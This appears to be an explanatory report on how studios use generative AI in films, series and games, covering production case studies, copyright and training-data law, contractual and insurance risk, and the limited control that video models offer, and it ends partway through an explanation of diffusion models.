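**Faces and voices.** Neowin reports that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* (2025) used AI along with technology from Eyeline, Netflix's VFX company, to make characters look younger in a flashback. Netflix's Ted Sarandos has said that making characters look younger in *Pedro Páramo* (2024) cost a fraction of what it did in *The Irishman* (2019). According to Narayan and colleagues, he said the entire budget of *Pedro Páramo* was about what *The Irishman* had spent on VFX. The comparison is weak evidence of how much money AI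 saves, because the films were made five years apart and altered different actors for different amounts of screen time.

Studios also use AI for voice work, which audiences hear directly. *The Brutalist* (2024) used it to improve Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue, which set off a public argument. Viewers may object less to the technique than that argument suggests. Duke University describes a survey in which most respondents accepted AI for dubbing and VFX, although the largest group thought films using AI should not be eligible for major awards.

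AI-generated translations and placeholder text can end up in released games. In 2025, the Polish developer 11 bit studios admitted that it had used AI to translate the subtitles of some videos in *The Alters* because time was short. It also said that it had left a piece of generated text, meant as a placeholder, in the game by mistake.

**Testing and live operations.** Games need far more testing than films because players can do things in any order. A studio can run automated players that try thousands of routes to find crashes or gaps in walls. After release, it can train a model on former players' records, such as how often they logged in and how often they lost, to find patterns that came before they quit. The model then estimates how likely each current player is to quit, and the studio can offer a reward to those most at risk.

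### Five productions

The best-documented productions come from people with a stake in the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Netflix bought Ben Affleck's film technology company InterPositive in March 2026, reportedly for up to $600 million. The director Jon Erwin, who made two of the productions below, runs an AI production company. Filmmakers disclose much less about other productions. According to GeekTyrant's *Ben Affleck Used AI for "Lots of Things"*, Affleck said he had used AI for many things on his Netflix thriller *Animals* but would not say where. The available examples therefore probably over-represent successes that somebody wants to advertise.

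The series *El Eternauta* (2025), also known as *The Eternaut*, includes a scene in which a building in Buenos Aires collapses. Kevin Baillie, head of studio at Eyeline, told Hogg that the team started with a crude, low-resolution version of an apartment building in a city block to fix the layout. They used several AI models to restyle it, then put the result into a video diffusion model, which turns random noise into moving pictures step by step, to add movement. Artists guided the process and repeated it many times. Only a few shots in the series were fully generated.

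According to The Independent, Sarandos said the sequence was finished ten times faster than with traditional methods and called it the first AI-made final footage in a Netflix original. A large time saving is plausible, since the usual method involves simulating how the walls break and where the pieces fall. But the figure comes from Netflix, which paid for the work and owns the VFX house that did it, and it covers only one sequence. If that sequence would have taken 5 percent of a production's effects hours, making it ten times faster would cut the total by 4.5 percent.

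***The American Experiment* (2026).** TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* reports that this documentary series contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced material, including crowds, battles and establishing shots (wide views that show where a scene takes place). Historical documentaries need many such shots but seldom have the budget to stage them. According to Fortune, Netflix made those minutes twice as fast and at half the cost. That speedup is much smaller than the tenfold one Netflix claimed elsewhere, but it covers much more footage and is probably the better guide to what a studio can expect over a long stretch of work. Both figures are Netflix's own.

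***Young Washington* (2026).** Erwin, the director, said in a Variety interview republished by Hiru News that his historical drama used AI in about 100 shots. For a scene in which George Washington nearly drowns in an icy river, the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, added artificial ice and filmed the actors close up. Generative tools then helped make the wider views. Erwin also filmed two executives in street clothes and used AI to put them in British uniforms and on horseback. The film's five AI artists used Luma, Amazon's Project Nara and Magnific, which are platforms that bundle several models.

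Erwin called the method safer and cheaper but gave no figure for the saving. The crew also kept using older techniques, including conventional VFX to multiply the extras in wide shots. Viewers couldn't always tell AI footage from conventional VFX. *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director* (D'Silva, 2026) quotes one who guessed from the lighting and movement that certain clips were AI, while Erwin said that some critics had mistaken ordinary VFX for generated images.

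***The Old Stories: Moses* (2026).** In this three-part series, also by Erwin, AI generated much of the architecture and desert as well as the supernatural events, the Miami Herald reports. TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up* reports that Erwin said the team prepared the series in three weeks and shot it in one. A crew of 100 filmed it on a stage in Los Angeles, and the Miami Herald estimates that such a production would traditionally have needed months and several locations. In an announcement by its partner Luma AI, Erwin's company called the method the industry's first "final pixel" workflow with generative AI at scale. "Final pixel" means that the generated images themselves appear in the finished series.

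Much of the time saved came from not travelling, which doesn't require AI. Erwin compared the shoot to *Avatar* and *The Mandalorian*, which put actors in digital worlds without this kind of AI. The one-week figure doesn't show how much time AI saved compared with shooting a series on a similar stage with backgrounds that artists built by hand. AI may still have made the shoot possible on a smaller budget, because building a digital desert and an ancient city by hand takes a lot of labour.

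***Arc Raiders* (2025).** This online shooter by the Swedish studio Embark uses both kinds of AI. The studio used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to make multi-legged robots walk. It also used a text-to-speech model, trained on actors it had hired, for short lines such as item and place names. Virgil Watkins, the game's design director, told the games site PCGamesN in 2025 that the model saved the studio from calling an actor back each time it added an item. The saving continues after release because the game keeps adding items, but Watkins gave no figure for it.

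Watkins also said that *Arc Raiders* used no generative AI, but its players hear new speech that a model produced from text, which is generative AI by most definitions. People who agree on the facts about the game could therefore give opposite survey answers if they define the term differently.

### Why assistive use spreads first

Mistakes do little harm when nobody outside the studio sees the output. If a chatbot's script fails, the artist can correct it or write another, and a bad concept picture can be thrown away. A flawed face in a finished shot means more work or, if the studio misses it, embarrassment in the cinema. The two obstacles that Animum's respondents named most often, legal issues and lack of control, also matter far more for final content.

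Assistive use can be valuable as well as safe, because early decisions determine what later departments spend. One person Narayan and colleagues interviewed had to choose between two ways of making a shot. The cheaper way was to arrange flat images at different depths, and the more expensive way was to rebuild the whole scene in 3D. With a chatbot, the interviewee could work through the logic of both before pulling an artist off another task. Finding out halfway through that the choice was wrong would have cost far more than using the chatbot.

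Some companies have formally separated their AI experiments from production. Cinesite set up a unit called TechX that experiments with duplicating crowds, replacing objects and transferring visual styles. McNamara told Hogg that the unit was not using these technologies directly on productions at the time.

### Why VFX takes up AI faster than other departments

Animum's respondents saw AI spreading fastest in VFX. That impression partly reflects who they were, since three of the seven companies that Sostav names are VFX houses. Netflix's statement that most of its AI work is in post-production independently supports the finding, although post-production includes more than VFX.

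VFX houses divide a film into shots, many of them only a few seconds long, and each shot goes through its own versions, notes and approval. A supervisor can therefore try AI on one shot, reject the result and return to the old method without disturbing the next. This let *Young Washington* combine generated views of a river with conventionally duplicated crowds. Changing a character's digital skeleton, however, affects every animator who works on that character. Character animation is also among the hardest tasks for AI, according to Sostav. In a game, the same 3D model may appear in any light and from any side, so approving one view doesn't show that the others will look right.

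VFX artists were also ready for AI tools. Narayan and colleagues found that artists readily compared them with software they knew, such as Nuke, in which they build an image by linking separate operations. The researchers thought that pipelines and contracts limited adoption more than a lack of skill or interest did.

VFX companies also turn to AI because it promises lower costs. They compete for fixed-price work and sometimes go bankrupt. Their workers have little power to refuse. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, but most VFX workers have no union, and Narayan and colleagues write that these workers often experience new technology as inevitable.

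But Paul Salvini, DNEG's global chief technology officer, told Hogg that the AI toolset for visual effects was still in its infancy. If VFX leads the other departments and its largest companies still describe their tools this way, a low figure for studios as a whole is easier to believe.

### What AI has done to VFX work so far

Narayan and colleagues interviewed 15 VFX artists with credits on Hollywood blockbusters and compared their accounts with news coverage from January to June 2025. Executives in the press predicted that AI would soon take over repetitive work such as rotoscoping, but junior artists said they were still rotoscoping by hand.

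Both could be right. A tool that does three quarters of the work still leaves some to do on every shot, and a studio that saves time on each shot may accept more of them. Some juniors may also have worked at companies that hadn't bought the tools. Either way, the artists had to plan their careers around a prediction that didn't match their daily work, and one doubted it was worth learning AI in their own time.

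AI mainly benefited senior people, who could test an idea and drop it before assigning anyone to it. Some of the work moved to artists later in the pipeline, who had to check or rebuild what a model had produced. In the team's earlier research, many artists had said they would reconsider staying in the industry if cleaning up after AI became routine. None of the 15 gave AI's effect on production as a reason to leave, perhaps because they still treated its output as a rough guide they could ignore.

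Fifteen interviews can't establish whether AI has eliminated jobs. Many artists declined to take part because they were tired of conditions in the industry, so the sample may be missing the unhappiest. The interviews also took place before Netflix announced its work on *El Eternauta* and well before it counted 300 titles. The finding that studios rarely, if ever, used AI for final images describes early 2025 better than late 2026. The finding about junior artists may have stayed accurate for longer, since FICAM was still describing automatic rotoscoping as a partial solution in February 2026.

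## Why is copyright law the obstacle named most often?

A studio that uses generated material may find that it doesn't own the material, that the material infringes someone else's copyright, or that the developer trained the model unlawfully. As of late 2026, American law is fairly clear about ownership, but the leading rulings on training concern books and legal summaries, not pictures or video. Studios still have to promise distributors and insurers that they hold the rights to everything in a film or game and that nothing in it infringes. That requirement is a large part of the reason 57 percent of respondents to the Animum survey named intellectual property and the law as a main barrier.

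### Can the studio own the output?

A copyright owner can stop others from copying, adapting, selling or showing a work. A studio can legally use a picture that nobody owns, but so can its competitors, which is a serious drawback for a company that makes its money from exclusive characters.

In the United States, only a human can be an author under copyright law. The leading case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, concerns *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made without human help by the "Creativity Machine" that computer scientist Stephen Thaler built (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court held that copyright requires meaningful human creative authorship.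 The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, but Hicks Johnson's *The Supreme Court Declines to Answer AI's Authorship Question* notes that this was not a ruling on the merits, so the Court could still take up the issue in another case.

Thaler's case was extreme. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026), his petition asked about works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Film artists seldom work that way. They write prompts, reject most of the results and repaint the rest.

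The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, that prompts alone don't make the user the author of the output, because with current models the user doesn't control how a prompt becomes a picture. Revising the prompt repeatedly doesn't change that. A person can still hold copyright in part of the result by supplying a drawing of their own that remains recognisable in the output, by altering the output creatively, or by selecting and arranging generated pieces in an original way. Using AI as an aid doesn't affect the copyright in the rest of a work.

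The Office has applied this reasoning to individual applications. In 2023 it registered the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the separate images that its author had generated with Midjourney. In 2025 it registered the selection and arrangement of the parts of *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had regenerated one area after another. The Office refused to register the artist Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although he had entered at least 624 prompts, and he challenged the refusal in a federal court in Colorado.

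Judges don't have to follow the report, but the Office decides what to register, and the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing anyone for copying it. Applicants must also disclose any AI-made part that is more than trivial.

The Office denies authorship to people who prompt a model because they can't determine what it will produce, and 55 percent of Animum's respondents complained of a similar lack of control. The Office left open whether better tools could change its conclusion, so tools that offer more control might also strengthen a studio's claim to own what it makes.

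European Union law protects an author's "own intellectual creation", which also suggests that a human must make the creative choices. In 2023, however, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion because the user had chosen the prompts and settings. A studio that releases a film worldwide could therefore hold copyright in a generated image in one market but not in another.

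### Can the output infringe someone else's work?

To win a copyright case in the United States, an owner has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the part that copyright protects. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so anyone can draw a dragon with glass scales, but it may protect a particular dragon's face, proportions and markings.

Copyright owners seldom have direct evidence of copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are suspiciously alike. An artist who has never seen the older work can argue that the likeness is a coincidence, which is a complete defence. AI weakens that defence because the model may have been trained on a picture the artist never saw. The artist may still be liable, because a person can infringe copyright without meaning to.

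The risk is also hard to spot. An artist will notice a creature with a leg missing, but probably not its resemblance to a monster in an obscure comic. Searching for similar images is better at catching close copies of well-known pictures than borrowed designs seen from a new angle.

Copying a single design can lead a court to block a film's distribution. *12 Monkeys* (1995) included a chair and surrounding room based on a drawing by the architect Lebbeus Woods, who had not given permission. In 1996 a New York judge ordered Universal to stop distributing the film with those scenes in it. Universal objected that they took up less than five minutes of a film of over two hours, but the judge looked instead at how much the filmmakers had taken from the drawing. The studio then settled with Woods.

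The case matters for concept art even though artists usually rebuild the generated picture, because Universal's crew had also rebuilt the drawing, as a physical set. Rebuilding a generated design can give the studio more of its own work to protect, but it doesn't remove an infringement if the borrowed features are still there.

Hollywood studios know the copyright risk of generative AI well because they are suing over it themselves. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, alleging that it had copied their characters without a licence. Naraghi's *Major Studios Strike Back* describes this as the first time major Hollywood studios had directly sued a generative AI company. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit a few months later, and the court combined the two. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without permission. Olshan's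 *The Future of Copyrights and AI* reports that Midjourney describes its model as designed "to produce original images in response to user instructions".

In mid-October 2026 the case was still in the evidence-gathering stage. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a judge approved terms under which Midjourney must hand over all the pictures and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. In July, Midjourney had also asked the court to reject the claim that it was responsible for its users' infringements. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports its argument that a service isn't liable merely because some customers use it to infringe. The argument relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability. Law360's *Disney,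 Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The court had not ruled on the motion when PayAuthors described it.

That dispute matters to studios that use AI because Midjourney's argument shifts responsibility towards its customers. If that argument succeeds, a copyright owner who finds an infringing design in a film will have even more reason to pursue the company that released it.

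The same three studios are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. In May 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), the studios had made a plausible claim that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses of their characters infringed copyright, both directly and through its users. A plausible claim is enough for the case to go ahead, but the studios still have to prove it.

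The litigation also gives these studios a reason to be careful about their own use of AI. Midjourney wants their internal AI records, but a judge had limited disclosure to uses that led to images or video for consumers. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that the company is trying to lift that limit. Midjourney argues that if the studios train models on unlicensed work for storyboards or ideas, this would show that the practice is normal in the industry. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, also describes the demand as covering the studios' internal use of AI. If the limit is lifted, a studio's internal storyboard experiments could be used as evidence against it.

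### Did the developer train the model lawfully?

AI developers copy enormous numbers of works to train their models. In the United States, whether they need permission depends mostly on fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. They are more likely to excuse copying that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

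| Case | Material | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS (US, 2026) | Summaries of points of law | Not fair use |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US, 2025) | Books | Fair use to train on purchased books, but not to keep a library of pirated ones |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US, 2025) | Books | Fair use on the evidence before the judge |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany, 2025) | Song lyrics | Lyrics that the model had memorised infringed copyright |
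| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK, 2025) | Photographs | The model was not itself an infringing copy, and the court did not decide whether the training was lawful |

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the ROSS decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), ROSS was building a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of Westlaw's short summaries to frame the questions. The appeals court upheld a finding that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 summaries, and rejected fair use because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly.

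Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That objection matters little for creatures and costumes, which artists can design in many ways. A more important limit on applying the ruling to film is that ROSS's program retrieved existing passages from judges' opinions and didn't generate new text.

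The two California rulings on books favoured the developers, but for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Wallis (2025) explains that the Bartz judge accepted training on books that Anthropic had bought. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that the company later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies, after facing potential liability of more than $1 trillion. According to Contreras (2026), the Kadrey judge said that training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won only because the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly. Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker* reports that the same judge refused to allow an early appeal on whether pirating a work for training is itself an infringement.

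A larger case against OpenAI, brought in New York by the New York Times and others, still had no fair-use ruling on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that a duty to pay for licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that training isn't transformative and that a healthy market for training licences already exists. The law professor Matthew Sag disputes the claim about the market, arguing that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026).

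Even a clear win for OpenAI might not protect video generators. A language model that learned from news articles can translate an email or correct code, which makes it easier to argue that training served a new purpose. A video generator learns from films and produces footage that competes with films, so it looks more like ROSS's competing search engine. Music publishers already make a similar argument against Anthropic. According to Williams, they say song lyrics are useful as training data only for generating lyrics. The closest test for pictures may be Andersen v. Stability AI, in which artists are suing the makers of image generators. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) expected motions that could decide that case before the end of the year.

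The European Union has no general fair-use rule, but it allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. *Singin' in the RAM* (Jiménez Serranía, 2026) explains that research bodies may mine material they can lawfully access. Companies may too, unless the owner has reserved the rights. For online material, the reservation must be in a form that software can read. Legal scholars disagree about whether the exception covers training generative AI. Supporters point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to respect such reservations, which would make little sense if the exception didn't apply to them. Opponents reply that the EU wrote the exception before anyone trained models on this scale. In 2026, the European Parliament adopted a report supporting the opponents' position.

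European courts also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, Germany's music-rights society, after finding that OpenAI's model contained copies of lyrics it had memorised. In the same month the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it didn't store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain.

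A court win in New York wouldn't settle the copyright question in Europe. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American position with Recital 106 of the AI Act, which says that developers offering general-purpose models in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained them.

A studio that types prompts into a supplier's website makes no training copies, so the claims in these cases fall on the developer. A studio that trains or adapts a model itself is more exposed because it does its own copying. Running a model in-house, as studios can with ComfyUI, could also create a risk. If a model contains copies of protected works, as the Munich court found, a studio that downloads the model may be copying those works too. The London court's view would make that claim much harder to bring successfully. A studio could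 also lose access to a model if a court made the developer withdraw it, which would hurt an online game with years of updates ahead more than a finished film.

### How these doubts reach a production

A producer needs a chain of title, the documents proving that it owns or has licensed every part of a work. The writer, composer, designers and VFX vendors all sign contracts that transfer or license their rights. A picture that a model made on its own has no copyright to transfer or license, even if the AI supplier's terms hand over whatever rights the supplier has in the output.

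The producer then makes warranties to its distributor, typically promising in the contract that it owns the film and that nothing in it infringes anyone's rights. It usually adds an indemnity, a promise to pay the distributor's losses if a warranty proves false. Some distributors might accept a few generated backgrounds that nobody owns if the producer discloses them, but a lead character that competitors could legally copy would be much harder to sell.

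Distributors also usually require errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement and defamation. Before covering a film, the insurer asks how the producer cleared the script, music and title, and it may also ask about generative AI. The insurer can charge more for AI material or exclude it from the policy. An exclusion could leave the producer unable to meet the distributor's terms, and a careless answer to these questions could give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

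Vendors often carry the most risk in proportion to what they earn. A client normally requires a VFX vendor to promise that its work is original and to cover the client's losses if it isn't. If AI would save a vendor $300,000 on a contract but a successful claim would cost it $20 million, a 1.5 percent chance of such a claim would cancel out the saving. The vendor also competes on price, so it may have to pass most of the saving on to the client while keeping all of the risk. This helps explain the restrictions on client projects that Luminate found.

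A game developer makes similar promises to its publisher. Games carry an additional risk because players can take the files apart and find material the studio forgot was there.

### One creature, from prompt to toy

Suppose an artist asks an AI model for a six-legged predator with glass scales. The artist keeps the body but repaints the head and adds new markings. The studio then uses the creature in a film, a game and a line of toys. The table shows how the Copyright Office's approach would apply, assuming the generated body doesn't infringe anyone else's work.

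| Step | What people add | What US copyright probably protects | What a competitor could still copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | A written description | The wording, if it is original enough | The whole generated picture |
| Repainting | A new head and markings | The artist's additions | The generated body |
| 3D model | The unseen side, joints and fine detail | Creative choices that the picture did not dictate | Shapes that came straight from the picture |
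| Film | Animation, lighting, camera work and story | The film as a whole and everything people made for it | The generated body, in a different film |
| Game | Code, behaviour and animation | The code and everything people made for it | The generated body and the rules of the game |
| Toy | The sculptor's changes and the packaging | Those additions | A toy with the same body and a different head |

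Labour alone, however skilled, doesn't create copyright. In Meshwerks v. Toyota (2008), an American appeals court refused to protect digital models of Toyota's cars because their makers had aimed only to reproduce the vehicles accurately. A modeller who faithfully copies an AI-generated creature could face the same objection, but has a much better claim to any details they invent, such as the creature's back or the way its legs fold.

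The film loses the least protection, because anyone who pirates it copies protected camera work, acting, music and animation along with the creature. Copyright also protects some characters separately from their films. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, the federal appeals court that covers California required such a character to have physical and conceptual qualities, to be recognisable wherever it appears, and to be especially distinctive. The predator's name, habits and part in the story would help it qualify, since writers made them up. But a court might well exclude the AI-generated body when deciding what the studio owns.

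Merchandise is the weakest point because buyers pay almost entirely for the creature's appearance. A toy company pays the studio for the exclusive right to use that appearance, which the studio can't promise if anyone may copy it. Trademark law can protect the name and logo, and sometimes a shape that buyers associate with one company, but that association takes time to build.

The studio could have avoided much of this by having the artist draw the creature first. The Office would then protect any parts of the drawing still recognisable in the generated version. The finished picture might look the same with or without the drawing, so the studio would need to keep the drawing to show what the artist contributed.

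The table would be of little help if the generated body resembled somebody else's monster. Repainting the head might not be enough to avoid infringement, and the copyright owner could make claims over the film, the game and the toys. Those products may have different distributors and insurers, so one generated picture could lead to several disputes at once.

### What the remedies fix

Some suppliers say they train only on material they have a right to use. *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (gen-ai.news, 2026) says that Adobe trains Firefly on licensed and public-domain material. On 9 November 2026, Disney and Adobe announced that they would use a service called Firefly Foundry to build generative models tailored to Disney's properties. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the companies call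 the models "human-centered and artist-led", while *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) describes the tools as a way to automate concept art.

Using a model trained on licensed data greatly reduces the copyright risk from training, but may not eliminate it. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly came from AI generators, including Midjourney, because contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library. Those generators may have been trained on works that Adobe never licensed.

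Training a model on licensed work doesn't make anyone the author of its output. Disney can partly avoid this problem because it already owns its characters. A generated picture of an existing Disney character may contain nothing new that Disney can own, but a competitor who copied it would still be copying Disney's character. Disney can also use a model to imitate its designs without infringing anyone else's rights in them. A small studio inventing a new creature has neither advantage, so the ownership rule favours companies with large back catalogues and may encourage them to use AI on sequels first.

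Several AI companies offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them if somebody sues over the output. This helps most when the supplier is rich and the promise isn't capped at a low amount. The terms usually exclude customers who turned off safety filters, asked for a known character or altered the output in a way that caused the infringement. The last exclusion is awkward for film studios, because their artists alter nearly everything and must do so for the studio to own the result. An indemnity also covers only claims by other people, so it doesn't compensate the studio when a competitor legally copies a creature that copyright doesn't protect.

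A studio can document human work by saving sketches, prompts, intermediate versions and layered files, together with the name of each artist. These records help it complete a registration form truthfully and show which parts a person made. Participants at a Spanish industry event in September 2026 called for traceability, along with attention to rights and professional judgement, according to Audiovisual451's *La IA entra en el pipeline audiovisual* (2026). The records take little work if the pipeline software makes them automatically, but they are nearly impossible to reconstruct two years later. They can also be used against the studio, since a logged prompt for "a creature like" a famous one is strong evidence for the owner of the original.

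Agreements between Hollywood and AI companies have so far done little for studios that want to use AI in production. In February 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, soon sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop infringing the studios' copyrights. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the letter was the MPA's first of this kind to a major AI company, and that it accused ByteDance of "pervasive and widespread infringement".

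On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding. According to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026), the memorandum sets out stronger safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream in services such as TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, and commits the parties to keep cooperating as the technology develops. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* says it ends the standoff "at least officially". AskFuzz's *ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood MPA*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, calls it a truce, not a licensing deal, and says the studios receive no payment for their catalogues.

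Better safeguards make Seedance less likely to generate a recognisable Hollywood character for a production, but they may do nothing for an independent illustrator whose work isn't in an MPA member's catalogue. An agreement about output also doesn't give permission for past training, so a producer shouldn't treat it as clearance to use Seedance in a film.

In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement that would let people make videos with more than 200 Disney characters in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Disney was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了*, a 2026 article on the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was shutting Sora down, and the partnership ended before Disney completed the investment. OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to robotics and simulating the world, while insiders said Sora used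 too much computing power.

Copyright therefore doesn't seem to have ended the Sora deal. *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney turned to TikTok a few months later for fan-made shorts with its characters. *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* (CBS News, 2026) describes a deal that lets users draw on Disney's films and series. Like the Sora agreement, it gives outsiders access to Disney's characters. Neither deal would have helped a Disney producer determine whether a newly generated creature was safe to put in a film. The Sora deal also showed that a production can lose a tool for purely commercial reasons, even when the characters' owner and the AI company agree on the copyright terms.

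### Is the legal risk overstated?

There is a good case that studios worry too much about copyright. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of American cases by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 suits against AI companies as of 31 August 2026. The best-known disputes over training are with the companies that build models, and a studio that buys access to a model isn't a party to those disputes.

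The law on training may also be moving in developers' favour. Sag argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the Justice Department's position follows older rulings on search engines and plagiarism detection, in which courts allowed copying that didn't convey the original expression to the public. The department also rejects the theory that AI harms authors merely by flooding the market with competing works. If the New York court agrees, suppliers will have less reason to withdraw their models and more money to honour their indemnities.

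Artists often change AI output before release. The lawyer Randall McCarthy told Bloomberg Government, "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting." Studios already manage similar risks in ordinary production, since human designers also copy, sometimes without knowing it. A studio loses almost nothing if it can't copyright a distant crowd or a stormy sky. According to Сизов, even the studios suing Midjourney have said through their lead lawyer that they want the company to stop copying their films and series, but don't want to close it or stop the technology.

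Much of this argument is about training, but a producer's warranty covers the finished film. Sag himself notes that the Justice Department separates the training process from any infringing output, and that the judge is free to ignore its filing. Even if a developer won every case about training, its customer could still lose a case over a monster in its film. McCarthy's point also doesn't help after the film is released, because the artist's painting is finished by then.

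The number of suits against AI companies is a poor guide to how often studios will face claims. The map doesn't cover suits against users, and films with a lot of generated material are so recent that many copyright owners may not have noticed a resemblance yet. Small risks also add up over a production. If each of 100 generated shots had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking a claim, the film would have a nearly 10 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of facing at least one. Nobody knows the real rate, which also makes it hard for insurers to price the risk.

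The caution therefore makes most sense for lead characters, merchandise and anything else a studio needs to own exclusively. It makes less sense as a reason to stop an artist using a chatbot to write a file-renaming script, because the studio doesn't need to own the script and the audience never sees it. Concept art falls in between, because a studio can discard the generated picture and still carry its most recognisable features into the film, as the makers of *12 Monkeys* did with a drawing.

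## What does lack of control over results mean?

Much of the work on a film or game is changing things that already exist. A director might typically ask for the same shot, but with a darker coat and the character turning later. In a conventional 3D scene, an artist can make both changes and leave the rest alone. With a video model, the artist often has to generate the shot again, and the new version may have different buttons on the coat, a different room or a slightly different face. Sostav doesn't report how Animum worded the question, but the 55 percent who named lack of control probably had mainly this problem in mind.

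### One note, two ways of working

A 3D scene file stores the woman, her coat, the room, the lamps and the camera as separate objects. The coat's colour is a few numbers, and the turn is a set of keyframes, which are poses an animator has set at particular moments. To follow the note, the artist lowers the colour values, delays the keyframes by a second and renders the shot again. The team has usually settled the rest of the shot by then. Blender's *Creating “Il Baracchino”*, an account of an Italian animated series, describes a layout stage at which the team worked out where to put the camera, characters and lights in each shot.

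The change still creates more work. A later turn makes the coat swing differently, so the cloth simulation has to run again, and an actor who reacts to the turn must react later. But the artist can predict these consequences, and the coat will have the same number of buttons.

A video model produces only pixels, so the coat isn't a separate object. Making it darker is still fairly easy, because a compositor can cut it out and adjust its colour, as they would with filmed footage. Making the woman turn a second later is much harder, because the frames of her waiting don't exist. Slowing down the start of the shot would delay the turn, but it would also slow down the traffic outside her window. Otherwise, somebody has to generate the missing frames or regenerate the whole shot.

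### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The picture is clean when a is 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates the noise. The training program adjusts the network to reduce the error over a vast number of pictures and noise levels. Some newer models use a closely related method called flow matching.

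To generate a picture, the computer works in the other direction:

1. It fills a grid with random numbers.
2. The network estimates how much of the grid is noise, given the prompt.
3. The computer removes part of that noise.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, often 20 to 50 times.
5. A decoder converts the finished grid into pixels.

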